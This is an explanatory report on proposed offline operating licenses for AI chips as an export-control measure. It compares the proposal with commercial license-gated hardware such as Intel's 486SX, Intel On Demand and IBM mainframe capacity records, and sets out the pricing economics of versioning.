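# Commercial License-Gated Hardware as a Precedent for AI Chip Operating Licenses

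## What an AI chip operating license is, and what commercial schemes can show

An operating license for an AI chip allows the chip to run at full capacity for a limited time or a limited amount of use. Without a current license, the chip stops or runs at reduced capacity. AI chips are specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. Today, anyone who has such a chip and can power it can use it until it wears out. Under a proposal that researchers call offline licensing, the chip itself would check for a current license signed by a regulator, without a network connection.

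As of late 2026, offline licensing for AI chips has been proposed but not implemented. Companies have sold processors, mainframes, engineering software, home solar systems and car features on similar terms, some of them for decades, and their experience is the closest thing to a trial of the idea. One large flaw in the comparison is that a vendor wants payment, while a regulator may want to refuse a license.

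### Why a chip might need a license

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restriction applies at the point of sale. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably find out who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper cites a reported case in which a buyer in Malaysia ordered 2,400 chips and then sent them on to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that large-scale smuggling now undermines the controls.

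A chip that needed a new license every few weeks would be a poor target for theft or smuggling. A thief could use it only until its current license expired. A smuggler would have to keep lying to a regulator to get new licenses, and the regulator could stop issuing them as soon as an inspection found the chips missing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, treating the license as a pause button for AI development. Renewals would normally be automatic, but an authority could refuse them if the risk rose. CNAS is more cautious about the same mechanism, and says that it neither implies nor recommends a power to shut chips down remotely at will. The two positions could use identical hardware, but they differ on how long each license lasts and who may refuse the next one.

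The license is designed to expire because a seemingly simpler "off" command might never reach the chip. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place that its holder has shielded and kept off the internet. The chip therefore has to stop working if no license renewal arrives.

### Petrie's firmware design, step by step

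Earlier proposals outlined offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described the simplest version that might work on existing chips, through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware.

The license is a small file with three entries: the device ID of one particular chip, a license number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's operations. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles. The regulator signs the file with a secret private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can be used to verify a signature but not to create one.

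1. On starting up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then searches its protected memory for a license it has not yet used.
2. It tests what it finds. The device ID must match its own, the license number must be higher than any it has accepted before, the allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must be the regulator's.
3. If no license passes, it reports that it has none and refuses to compute.
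4. If one passes, it records the license number permanently, so that nobody can spend that license twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. It works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and goes back to look for another license.

Petrie measures chip use in clock cycles because they closely track time in use and every AI chip can count them. Finer measures exist, such as arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, but Petrie aimed only to turn chips on or off. The owner of an air-gapped site, which is deliberately kept off outside networks, would collect the device IDs, send them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and load the licenses that came back. Petrie leaves open who the regulator should be. Chip makers could deliver the license files, but Petrie argues against making them the regulator because they might approve licenses to avoid the bad publicity of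 denying them.

All of this assumes the owner cannot alter the firmware, memory or meter, and Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only version.

### What has followed since 2024

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of twenty hardware mechanisms and still classed built-in off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as requiring research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rated only versions that rely on security features already in commercial chips as near-term. Ansari also repeats an older estimate that fully developed on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years of work, followed by four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

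Petrie's 2025 paper proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of small security blocks spread through the chip, each controlling some piece of essential logic. A block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the authorizer, and the authorizer returns a license valid only for that number. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU. This design requires a redesigned chip, whereas the 2024 version needed only a firmware update.

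Another line of work concerns slowing a chip instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated a GPU whose memory system could be restricted while it ran. Cutting one kind of on-chip memory to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while a language model was processing its prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating its answer. Slowing access to that memory did the reverse, reducing performance mainly during generation. A chip could therefore slow some kinds of work and spare others, though the team had runaway AI systems in mind more than unlicensed owners.

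*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based offline licensing, while seven include on-site inspectors.

The Chip Security Act, the related bill closest to passage in the United States, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they had been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), citing the text that a House committee passed in March, notes that a chip could do this by answering a signal that reveals roughly where it is, and that periodic inspections could also satisfy the requirement. In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding the act to the annual defense bill. The semiconductor industry's association had called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told a sponsor that they were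 feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Knowing where a chip is would give a regulator grounds for refusing a license, but it would not stop the chip from running.

### The parts of a license scheme

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) divides offline licensing into three parts: licenses, meters and throttling actions. These are enough for designing a chip, but commercial schemes also fail because of administrative and network problems, so a division into six parts is more useful here.

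The first is the entitlement, the vendor's record of what a customer has bought the right to use. It may cover a whole product or only dormant capacity, meaning hardware that is present but switched off until someone pays for it or authorizes it. In a regulatory scheme, the regulator's approval of the owner would replace the purchase.

The license then carries the permission to the machine. A node-locked license, such as Petrie's, is tied to one machine. A floating license belongs to a shared pool, and any permitted machine can use it, one at a time. Either kind may be a lease, which lasts for a fixed period and is renewed before it runs out.

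Machines receive licenses over a renewal channel, often from a license server, a computer that issues licenses and takes them back. Either the vendor or the customer can run the server, and Nvidia offers both arrangements for its licensed GPU software. When the customer runs it, the server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads the licenses and loads them manually.

The check determines whether a license is valid, and it can happen far from where the license was issued. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, requires this separation. A slow online process signs a license with a budget and an expiry date, and a fast process inside the machine must be able to enforce it without reaching the slow one.

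A clock or a meter tells the machine when the permission is used up. A clock measures elapsed time and a meter measures work.

The last is lapse behavior, which is whether the product warns, slows down or stops once its license and any grace period have ended. The grace period is the time a product keeps working fully after it should have obtained or renewed a license. Nvidia's software lets a virtual desktop run at full capacity for 20 minutes, then reduces its performance. Petrie's 2024 chip would stop. Ansari reports that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a scheme the same year in which an expired license would leave a GPU with 1% of its computing performance.

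### Outages against withdrawals

Under any renewable license, a machine cannot distinguish a broken connection from a refusal to renew, because in both cases no new license arrives. The only way to keep a broken connection from shutting the machine down is to let it run for a while without a new license, which also delays the shutdown after a refusal.

Suppose a license lasts for a period L, and the machine tries to renew it every r. At worst, an outage begins just before a scheduled renewal, when the license has L − r left to run. Any outage shorter than L − r therefore does no harm, provided the machine renews as soon as the connection returns. If the issuer decides to withdraw permission, the machine can keep working for up to L, because it may have just renewed.

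If a license lasts L = 30 days and the machine tries to renew it every r = 1 day, the machine keeps working through any outage shorter than 29 days, and a license withdrawn today can keep working for up to 30. Trying to renew more often would hardly change either figure. Only a shorter L makes withdrawal take effect sooner, and it reduces outage protection by the same number of days. A grace period adds its full length to both the outage the machine can survive and the delay before withdrawal takes effect.

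The license in Petrie's 2024 example allows a fixed amount of work, 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running continuously at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days. Unused licenses do not expire, so an owner who had saved ten of them could keep running for ten times as long after being refused a new one. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare permanent bits in which to record used licenses, which limits how short each license can be. If each license used one bit, a chip with a hundred spare bits and a five-year life would need licenses lasting about 18 days.

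The 2025 design prevents license hoarding because each license is issued in response to a random number that the chip has just generated. It also resets the allowance to zero whenever the chip loses power. A site that lost power and its connection at the same time would therefore be down until new licenses arrived, no matter how much time the old ones had left. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a license should be, a question that commercial vendors have had to answer.

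### What to ask of a commercial precedent

In the literature on AI chips, O'Gara and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues both cite Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to unlock features of server processors, as evidence that the approach works in the real world. The fact that a company once offered a product is weak evidence. It would be more informative to know whether the scheme worked reliably, whether buyers accepted it, how much people evaded it, and what happened when a license lapsed.

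Evidence from commercial schemes about reliability and lapsed licenses transfers best to a regulator, because a failed renewal stops a machine in the same way whatever the license is for. Evidence about buyers' acceptance transfers less well. A commercial buyer may get a lower price in return for accepting the lock, whereas the owner of a licensed AI chip might get only the right to buy the chip. Petrie has this inducement in mind for customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

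The difference between a license that depends on payment and one that a regulator can refuse matters most for evasion. A customer whose commercial license has lapsed can usually restore it by paying, and the vendor can bill later for unlicensed use, so vendors can tolerate some leakage (the share of use that takes place without a valid license). An owner whom a regulator has refused cannot fix the problem by paying and so has more reason to attack the lock, and billing the owner later would not undo a prohibited training run. Commercial locks also face weaker opponents. CNAS notes that their designers do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. A commercial lock that ordinary customers broke to save money would therefore be a bad sign for AI chips, while one they left alone would be much weaker evidence that a lock on AI chips would hold.

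## Why vendors ship hardware capacity that is switched off

A company may earn more by switching off capacity it has already paid to build into some machines than by selling every machine at full strength, because some customers would pay far more than others and the company usually cannot tell them apart. It therefore uses what economists call versioning, offering a full product at one price and a reduced product at a lower one, so that buyers sort themselves by which they choose.

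The practice is older than electronics. In *Versioning Information Goods*, Varian (1997) quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that ran third-class carriages without roofs. Dupuit argued that a roof would have cost little, but that the discomfort stopped passengers who could afford second class from traveling in third.

### A slowed printer and a reduced processor

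In 1989 Hewlett-Packard introduced a laser printer for homes and small businesses that printed five pages a minute. IBM's LaserPrinter printed ten but cost almost twice as much, and many of IBM's customers did not need the speed. A general price cut would have kept them, but IBM would have given up profit from customers who would pay for a fast printer. IBM instead launched the LaserPrinter E, which printed five pages a minute and sold for about the same price as Hewlett-Packard's. According to the economist McAfee, in *The Price is Right Mysterious*, the LaserPrinter E was the ordinary LaserPrinter with seven added chips whose only function was to delay each printing instruction by a few milliseconds.

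If so, the slower printer had more parts than the faster one. A launch report in the trade publication Tech Monitor conflicts with this on one point, describing a five-page engine supplied by another company, Okidata. But it also notes that the $1,500 printer could be converted into a ten-page LaserPrinter and used the same cartridge and options, which fits McAfee's account better.

Intel did something similar in 1991 with its 486 processor. The chip included a floating-point unit, circuitry that speeds up arithmetic with fractions, which helped people who used spreadsheets or design software but did little for word processing. Tredennick (1991), who asked in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report* whether Intel had "finally gone too far", listed three products that Intel made from essentially the same silicon. The complete 486DX cost $588, and the 486SX, with the floating-point unit disabled,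 cost $258. Owners of the 486SX could later buy the 487SX, a complete processor sold as an upgrade, for $799. Upgrading this way would have cost $1,057 in total for roughly what the 486DX offered at $588.

### How a reduced product can leave everyone better off

Deneckere and McAfee pointed out in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that deliberately degrading some products can benefit somebody without making anybody worse off (a Pareto improvement), even when the degraded product costs more to make.

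Suppose a vendor has three possible customers. One values the full product at 100 and a reduced version at 50. The other two each value the full product at 45 and the reduced version at 40. The full product costs 20 to make. The reduced version costs 21, because the vendor makes a full product and then spends 1 restricting it.

If the vendor sells only the full product, it has two sensible prices. At 100 it makes one sale and a profit of 80. At 45 it makes three sales and a profit of 25 on each, or 75 in total. It therefore charges 100, and the other two customers buy nothing.

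Now the vendor adds the reduced product at 40. The two low-value customers buy it, for a profit of 19 each. But the vendor can no longer charge 100 for the full product, because the high-value customer could buy the reduced one for 40, get something worth 50, and come out 10 ahead. The price p of the full product has to leave that customer at least as well off:

100 − p ≥ 50 − 40, so p ≤ 90.

Varian calls this the self-selection constraint. At prices of 90 and 40, the vendor earns 70 from the high-value customer and 38 from the other two combined, for a total of 108 instead of 80. The high-value customer gains 10. The other two pay what the reduced product is worth to them, so they are no worse off than before.

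The vendor reduces the product only because it cannot tell its customers apart. If it could identify each customer and prevent resale, it would sell everyone the full product, at 100 to one and 45 to the others, and earn 130.

### When some buyers lose

One more low-value customer is enough to turn the high-value customer's gain into a loss.

| | Two low-value customers | Three low-value customers |
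|---|---:|---:|
| Best single price for the full product | 100 | 45 |
| Profit at that price | 80 | 100 |
| Profit with versions at 90 and 40 | 108 | 127 |
| High-value customer's gain at the single price | 0 | 55 |
| High-value customer's gain with versions | 10 | 10 |

With three low-value customers, a vendor that could sell only one product would charge everyone 45. Versioning doubles the high-value customer's price to 90 and gives the other three a worse product, which costs 21 to make instead of 20 for the full one. The vendor's profit rises, but the combined gain of the vendor and its customers falls from 155 to 137. With eight or more low-value customers, the vendor also earns more by selling everyone the full product at 45.

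Shapiro and Varian (1998) give a similar example in their notes to *Information Rules*, a book on business strategy. Forty impatient customers value information at $100 if it arrives immediately and $40 if it arrives late. Sixty patient customers value it at $50 immediately and $30 late. Selling immediate delivery to everyone at $50 brings in $5,000. Charging $90 for immediate delivery and $30 for late delivery would bring in $5,400, but the impatient customers would each pay $40 more and the patient ones would get their information late.

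Varian's general rule is that versioning increases the total gain whenever the vendor would otherwise have served only its high-value customers, because the reduced version brings in people who would have gone without. If the vendor would have served everyone anyway, the total can rise or fall.

Versioning can also determine whether a product gets made at all. In another example from Shapiro and Varian, 100 people would pay $20 for a newsletter on Wednesday, another 1,000 would pay $6, and all 1,100 would pay $5 to get it on Friday. The best single price, $6, would bring in $6,600. Selling the Wednesday edition at $20 and the Friday edition at $5 would bring in $7,000. A newsletter that cost $6,800 to write would therefore cover its costs only with two editions. Chips also have high upfront costs and low costs per additional unit. In McAfee's illustration, a factory costs $3 billion, but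 one more $100 chip might cost 25 cents to make.

### Which capacity to switch off

Not every reduction separates customers well. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out when a reduced version pays in a market with a continuous range of customers. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same customer would pay for the reduced one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if the ratio

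(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the vendor would charge for the full product alone. In other words, the reduction has to hurt the customers who value the full product most, and hurt them more than in proportion. In the example above, the reduced product keeps half its value for the high-value customer and almost 90% for the others.

Selling a reduced version of a product is never profitable if every customer values it at the same fraction of the full version. McAfee (2006) uses this principle to contrast two consumer products in the lecture notes *Pricing*. Sharp sold a DVD player in the United States that could play European discs, but hid this feature from users. The restriction was probably sensible, because the people who wanted the feature were likely to be well-off travelers and most other customers would never miss it. Sony sold 60-minute and 74-minute MiniDiscs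 that differed only in a software instruction. McAfee doubts that this was profitable, since most people would value a disc roughly in proportion to its length.

Raw computing power may be closer to the MiniDisc. A customer with a steady supply of work, whether large or small, might value a half-speed processor about half as much as a full-speed one. Switching off a specialized feature should separate customers better, and Intel later did this in its server processors, charging customers to turn on accelerators for particular tasks. The model is only a rough guide here, because it assumes each customer buys at most one unit, while a data center buys thousands.

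### Dormant or defective

Intel sold the 486SX, a 486DX with its floating-point unit disabled, to compete with rival chip maker AMD at the low end of the market without lowering the price of its flagship, according to a former Intel employee who was product engineer for the first two versions of the chip. In the comments on OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, the engineer rejected a long-standing rumor that the 486SX was a 486DX whose floating-point unit had failed its tests. The engineer said that Intel disabled the unit with a wire inside the package and never tested it, that few chips came out faulty, and that most faults would have ruined the whole processor. The dates support this account, since Intel was shipping the complete chip in volume by late 1989, when faults should have been most common, but did not introduce the 486SX until mid-1991.

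Chip makers also sell partly defective chips. Another commenter on the same page said that makers now test each chip, permanently disable whatever does not work, and sell the result as a cheaper model. If there are not enough faulty chips to fill the orders, they disable parts of good ones. The disabled part may therefore have worked in one chip but not in another sold under the same name.

Dormant capacity has to work, because someone may pay to switch it on. The vendor must test it before sale and support it afterwards, even in machines whose owners never use it. The 486SX did not have dormant capacity in this sense, because Intel did not know whether the disabled floating-point unit in any particular chip worked, and customers who wanted floating-point arithmetic had to buy a second processor, which shut off the first. An AI chip under an operating license would be a clearer case, since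 all of its capacity would have to work whenever the chip was licensed.

Unused circuitry also takes up space on every chip. By about late 1992, Intel was selling 486SX chips made from a visibly smaller piece of silicon, and the engineer confirmed that a later version left out the floating-point unit. Once a reduced model sells in large enough numbers, designing it separately can cost less than making parts that nobody will use.

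### What a vendor gains from a lock it can open later

The 486SX and the MiniDisc left the factory in their final form. A vendor that can remove the restriction later needs only one model. In the three-customer example, it could sell everyone the restricted machine for 40 and charge 50 to unlock it. The high-value customer would again pay 90 in total, and the others would keep the restricted machine. Profit would be 107, which is 1 less than with two separate models, because the vendor now pays to put the lock on all three machines. If making and stocking a single model saved more than 1, the vendor would earn more than it would with two. But if the high-value customer could open the lock without paying, profit would drop to 57, below the 80 the vendor could have earned by selling only the full product.

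An upgrade that needs no new parts is also quicker and cheaper to deliver. Carmakers that limit a battery through software can increase its usable capacity remotely. Switching on capacity already installed in a business computer avoids a technician's visit and possibly an interruption to the customer's work. A customer unsure how much capacity it will need can start small, and the vendor has a good chance of selling it more later because the hardware is already in place.

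Some customers need extra capacity only a few days a year. They would not buy another machine for that, and one ordered when demand rose might arrive too late. IBM ships mainframes with spare processors that customers can turn on for these peaks. The vendor earns revenue from hardware that would otherwise sit idle, and the customer does not have to pay for peak capacity all year.

A vendor that sells permanent unlocks has a reason to cut the price later. After the high-value customer has paid 50, the vendor could earn another 10 by cutting the price to 5 and selling the unlock to the other two customers, who value the full product at 5 more than the reduced one. A high-value customer who expected the cut would wait for it. Basak's *Damaged Durable Goods, Upgrades, and the Coase Conjecture* analyzes this kind of market and finds that introducing a reduced product helps a vendor commit to its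 prices only if existing owners cannot buy from it again. Vendors of upgradable hardware do not meet this condition, because they sell upgrades to existing owners.

A recurring charge eases the problem. If everyone pays monthly, cutting the price for the other two customers also cuts it for the high-value customer, so the vendor has less reason to do so. Recurring charges can also vary with use. IBM once rented out its business machines cheaply and charged more than ten times cost for the punch cards they consumed. The cards served as a crude meter, so heavy users, who probably valued the machines most, paid most. The courts later stopped the arrangement.

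### A scheme built to say yes

All of these motives depend on the vendor being willing to unlock the capacity eventually. In the example, unlocking it costs the vendor almost nothing and brings in 50, which the vendor loses if it refuses a customer who is ready to pay. A vendor therefore has good reason to make approval fast and automatic, and to keep a paying customer's machine running when the records are in doubt. If a commercial scheme is lenient when something goes wrong, the reason may be the vendor's interest in future sales more than any limit of the technology.

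Unlike a vendor, a regulator earns nothing from approving an AI chip license, and a wrong approval could allow the use that the license was meant to prevent. Versioning works without the vendor knowing who its customers are, because their choices show what they would pay. A regulator cannot rely on those choices, because willingness to pay does not show whether someone should have the chip. A smuggler's client might value full capacity more than a university does, and would then choose the expensive version. The regulator therefore has to establish who the owner is and what the chip is for.

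If chip makers acted as the regulator and charged for licenses, every refusal would cost them a sale, on top of the bad publicity that worried Petrie.

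## Paid activation inside the processor: Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand let owners of some Xeon server processors pay to switch on features already in the chip. The processor itself checked a signed license before enabling a feature, which makes this the commercial scheme closest to offline licensing. But paid activations were permanent, so On Demand tested whether a chip maker could sell features unlocked this way, not what happens when a license expires.

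### A $50 upgrade for a desktop chip

Intel had sold an unlock of this kind once before. In 2010 it shipped the $99 Pentium G6951 with 1 MB of its 4 MB of cache (fast on-chip memory) disabled, along with Hyper-Threading, which lets each core work on two tasks at once. A $50 upgrade card restored both, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Wants $50 for Software Unlock of CPU Features* (2010). Later accounts often name the G6950, a nearly identical chip that Intel did not design for the upgrade. Owners ran an installer, entered a security key and restarted the computer. Intel officials told eWeek that the aim was to let people upgrade a PC without hiring a professional.

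The card made little sense for someone buying a new computer. According to WikiChip's *Intel Upgrade Service*, the hardware site PC Perspective noted that for only $15 more, a buyer could get a Core i3 instead of the Pentium and the card. The card could have suited an owner who needed more speed a few years later, but reviewers objected to paying for something the chip already had. Intel later dropped the service.

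### From Linux patches to a product

Intel first made the server version public in 2021, when it proposed adding a driver for "Software Defined Silicon" to Linux. *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022), a revised set of the same patches, described it as a way to activate extra features after manufacture. By November 2022 Intel had renamed it Intel On Demand. In the replies to *Add Intel On Demand text* (Box, 2022), one Linux developer asked whether unlocking features on silicon the user already owned was not "rather user hostile". The maintainer who reviewed the patches raised only technical points.

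TechRadar's *Intel officially launches its pay-as-you-go CPU platform* reported that Intel opened the program on its website in 2022 with no formal announcement and no prices. The first processors, Intel's 4th generation Xeons, followed in January 2023. On Demand was available on 36 of the 52 models, whose list prices ranged from $624 to $10,710 before any upgrade, according to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023).

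Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, told reporters that customers often do not know on the first day whether their software will use a given feature, and that On Demand let them put off paying for it until they knew. Lisa Spelman, who ran the Xeon business, said Intel had already tried the model with some customers on the two previous generations, and called it an opportunity to explore a new way of doing business.

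### What Intel switched off

Most of the dormant capacity was in accelerators, blocks of circuitry that do one kind of job faster or with less power than the processor's general-purpose cores. The larger of the two 4th-generation chip designs had four of each accelerator, and the smaller had one or two. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* counted how many models had the accelerators switched on at launch.

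| Feature | Purpose | Switched on as sold |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data | 44% of models |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes work among cores | 44% of models |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database work | 40% of models |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network | One in every model, all four in 27% |
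| Software Guard Extensions | Isolates sensitive code and data in protected memory | Maximum size of 512 GB in 37% of models |

For the 5th generation Intel added Virtual RAID on CPU, which manages groups of storage drives.

Some of these features could matter a lot to some customers. Intel measured speedups of up to three times on one database when it used the analytics accelerator. Other customers would never have missed the features, and this kind of difference between customers makes versioning profitable. But all of the features were extras, and a Xeon without any On Demand license was still a complete, working processor.

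Intel offered two ways to pay. Under the activation model, the customer bought a one-time license, which the manufacturer could install before delivery or the customer could add later. Under the consumption model, the customer paid according to use, either through a hardware provider such as HPE or Lenovo, or through a company that rents out physical servers, such as phoenixNAP.

### How the processor checked a license

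The Linux kernel documentation (2022) gives the sequence for switching on a feature.

1. The administrator writes an authentication key certificate to the processor's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
2. The administrator then writes a capability activation payload, the file that carries the license for a particular feature.
3. Hardware in the processor checks the payload against the certificate. If the payload is genuine, the processor changes its own configuration.
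4. A cold reboot, in which the machine loses power completely and starts again, finishes the activation.

The Linux driver only passes the files to the processor. Anyone can read and alter the driver's source code, but the processor accepts or rejects a license internally, and the driver cannot affect the result.

The license format that Intel (2022) published resembles the one Petrie proposed two years later for AI chips. Both contain a license number and the ID of one chip, which makes the license node-locked. Petrie's third entry is an allowance of clock cycles, whereas Intel's format has a list of codes for the features to enable.

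The stored certificate contains a fingerprint of a key belonging to the server manufacturer (OEM), which suggests that server manufacturers could sign licenses themselves. A regulator could delegate signing in the same way, although each additional signing key would also need protection.

Intel also limited activation attempts. The processor counts failed attempts between restarts and compares the count with a threshold, and it accepts only a set number of new licenses before it needs another restart. The format reserves three bits for each of these limits, so no limit can be higher than seven.

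### Proof of what is on and how much it runs

A processor with On Demand can produce two records. The state certificate lists the processor's installed licenses. The meter certificate contains a running total for each licensed feature, by default in seconds, and another for the time the processor has been powered on. Linux has supported the meter certificate since version 6.2.

The meter in Petrie's design counts down and stops the chip at zero, whereas Intel's counts up, and the published format contains nothing that would make the processor stop at a particular total. A provider could use Intel's readings to calculate a bill but would have to collect the money by ordinary means.

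Some versions of the hardware can also help prove that these records are authentic. Another device in the server sends the processor a challenge, and the processor replies with hashes of the memory that holds the two certificates. It can also sign these hashes. A signed meter reading could provide the proof of use that Petrie wants regulators to demand, and Intel had built the main parts needed to produce one into a commercial processor.

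### The administrator's work

If a customer ordered a feature with a new server, the factory activated it. Adding a feature later took more steps, which *Using Intel on Demand* (Lenovo, 2024) describes for Lenovo servers.

Lenovo emailed the customer an authorization code as proof of the entitlement. The administrator looked up the processor's ID number and entered it on Lenovo's website, together with the code and the server's model and serial number. The website produced an activation key, which the administrator downloaded and loaded through the server's management software. The administrator then cut the power to restart the machine. Lenovo invited customers to send back a report of the processor's state afterwards, but did not require it.

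All of this moved as files, so the server never had to contact Intel or Lenovo. Staff at an air-gapped site could have used the same procedure by carrying the key in by hand, much as Petrie envisages for AI chips.

Administrators could make mistakes in this procedure. Every processor in a server needed identical features, and an administrator with several keys had to install them in the order Lenovo issued them. One authorization code could cover 50 activations, but each key matched a single processor, so administrators had to collect many IDs for a large upgrade.

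When a processor failed, its licenses had to move to the replacement. Lenovo told administrators to read the old processor's ID before removing it, and the website then issued a new key for the new chip. Lenovo warned that customers who needed a part replaced often did not know that they had such keys or how to reinstall them, and said that its support staff would help. The transfer steps do not include disabling anything in the old processor, which is reasonable if it is broken. A regulator moving a license between two working AI chips would need evidence that the first had stopped operating.

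### Permanent activation and what it left untested

Intel's license format has no field for an expiry date, and Intel did not publish a way for a license to expire. The format has a flag that marks each license as valid, and Intel noted that a license could "potentially migrate" from one processor to another, so the designers had considered that a license might leave a chip.

Adding an expiry date to On Demand licenses would have taken more than an extra field, because every license needed a cold reboot to take full effect. If an AI chip needed a reboot for each renewal, an 18-day license would mean about a hundred restarts over five years, each interrupting the chip's work. Petrie's 2024 firmware avoids this by checking for the next license as soon as the current one is used up.

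Memory would be another constraint. The processor raises warnings when it has used 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates its license memory allows, and Lenovo lists running out of space as an error administrators might see. Intel's Linux tool was written to handle up to 16 licenses per processor, which would last less than ten months at 18 days each. A renewable version would have to overwrite old licenses safely or reserve much more memory. Petrie found the same difficulty with the spare permanent bits on existing AI chips.

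On Demand also provides little evidence about how reliable an operating license would be. If an activation failed, the server kept working without the accelerator, and the customer could call support. After a successful activation, the customer did not depend on Intel's website, Lenovo's records or anyone's willingness to renew. An AI chip that stops without a license would depend on equivalents of all three for as long as it was in use.

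### How the program ended

Intel archived its public On Demand repository on November 10, 2025, making it read-only, according to TechSpot. It also removed most of the program's pages from its website. Phoronix noticed both changes, and other outlets reported that Intel had ended the program. The repository held technical documentation, although Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* described it as containing the software that On Demand needed. The driver is part of Linux, so archiving the repository did not remove it.

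The next generation of processors, Xeon 6, provides better evidence. Killian pointed out in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that Xeon 6 does not have On Demand. Intel's test notes in its *Performance Index* list all four units of each accelerator as available on one Xeon 6 model, the 6972P.

This evidence supports the conclusion that Intel stopped developing On Demand and left it out of newer chips. It does not show that Intel has stopped selling activations for older chips. It includes no statement from Intel that the program is over, and a support article that Intel last reviewed on February 9, 2026 still described On Demand accelerators for 5th generation Xeons.

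If Intel does stop selling activations, capacity that customers have not unlocked will stay dormant, but features they have activated should keep working because the processor itself stores the permission. With expiring licenses, every machine would eventually shut down or slow down unless someone took over issuing renewals. A regulator that licensed AI chips this way would therefore need an issuer certain to outlast the chips.

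### Why it ended, and whether anyone broke it

Intel has given no public reason for dropping On Demand, and the press explanations are inferences. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* attributes the failure to customers who refused to pay for features on hardware they already owned, and adds that large cloud companies showed little interest. It gives no source or figures for either claim. Tom's Hardware also reports the complaint about paying twice for the same hardware, but says it is unclear whether the program was ever widely adopted. Neither Intel's documents nor this coverage includes the number of processors activated or the resulting revenue.

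When the program launched, Byrne predicted in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that it would fade because of administrative overhead. Small buyers would find the paperwork too burdensome, while large buyers could spread the work over many servers but had no need to upgrade them later. Lenovo's procedure makes the claim about small buyers plausible. If Byrne was right, weak demand from large buyers would matter less to an AI chip regulator, since its licenses would be compulsory, but the overhead would recur with every renewal.

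Competition may have contributed too. AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, did not charge to unlock features, and the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel told HPCwire that making users pay for silicon might not be a winning strategy. Intel also needed software companies to adapt their programs to its accelerators, but it had switched off most of the accelerators in more than half of its models. A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's review said this made failure "a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI chips would not have this problem, because their owners already have software that uses the capacity a license would control.

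None of these accounts reports that anyone defeated the activation check. Killian ended by hoping that someone would find a "jailbreak" for the locked processors, which suggests that none was known. But customers had little to gain from defeating the check. Those who wanted the accelerators could pay for them, choose a model that came with them switched on, or buy from AMD. Companies running Xeon servers would also have risked their warranties and support contracts.

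## Capacity records that expire: IBM mainframes

Intel On Demand sold only permanent activations, but IBM also sells temporary ones for its mainframes, the large computers that banks and other big organizations use to process transactions. If the customer doesn't renew a temporary activation before it expires, the machine switches off the extra processors, while the rest of the mainframe keeps working. Customers whose mainframes have no connection to IBM can renew by carrying files to the machines, much as the owner of an air-gapped AI chip would under offline licensing.

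### How a record changes the machine

IBM often builds more processors into a mainframe than the customer has bought. The smallest version of the z17, which IBM introduced in 2025, has 43 processors available to the customer and the largest has 208, according to IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025). A customer may have paid for only ten, and the others stay dormant until a configuration record, a file that IBM prepares for that machine, changes how many processors run and how fast. The hardware is already in place, so the machine can keep working during the change.

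IBM's model numbers show both settings. A 710 has ten general-purpose processors running at full speed, and a 701 has one. IBM measures the resulting capacity in MSUs (millions of service units), which it also uses to price software.

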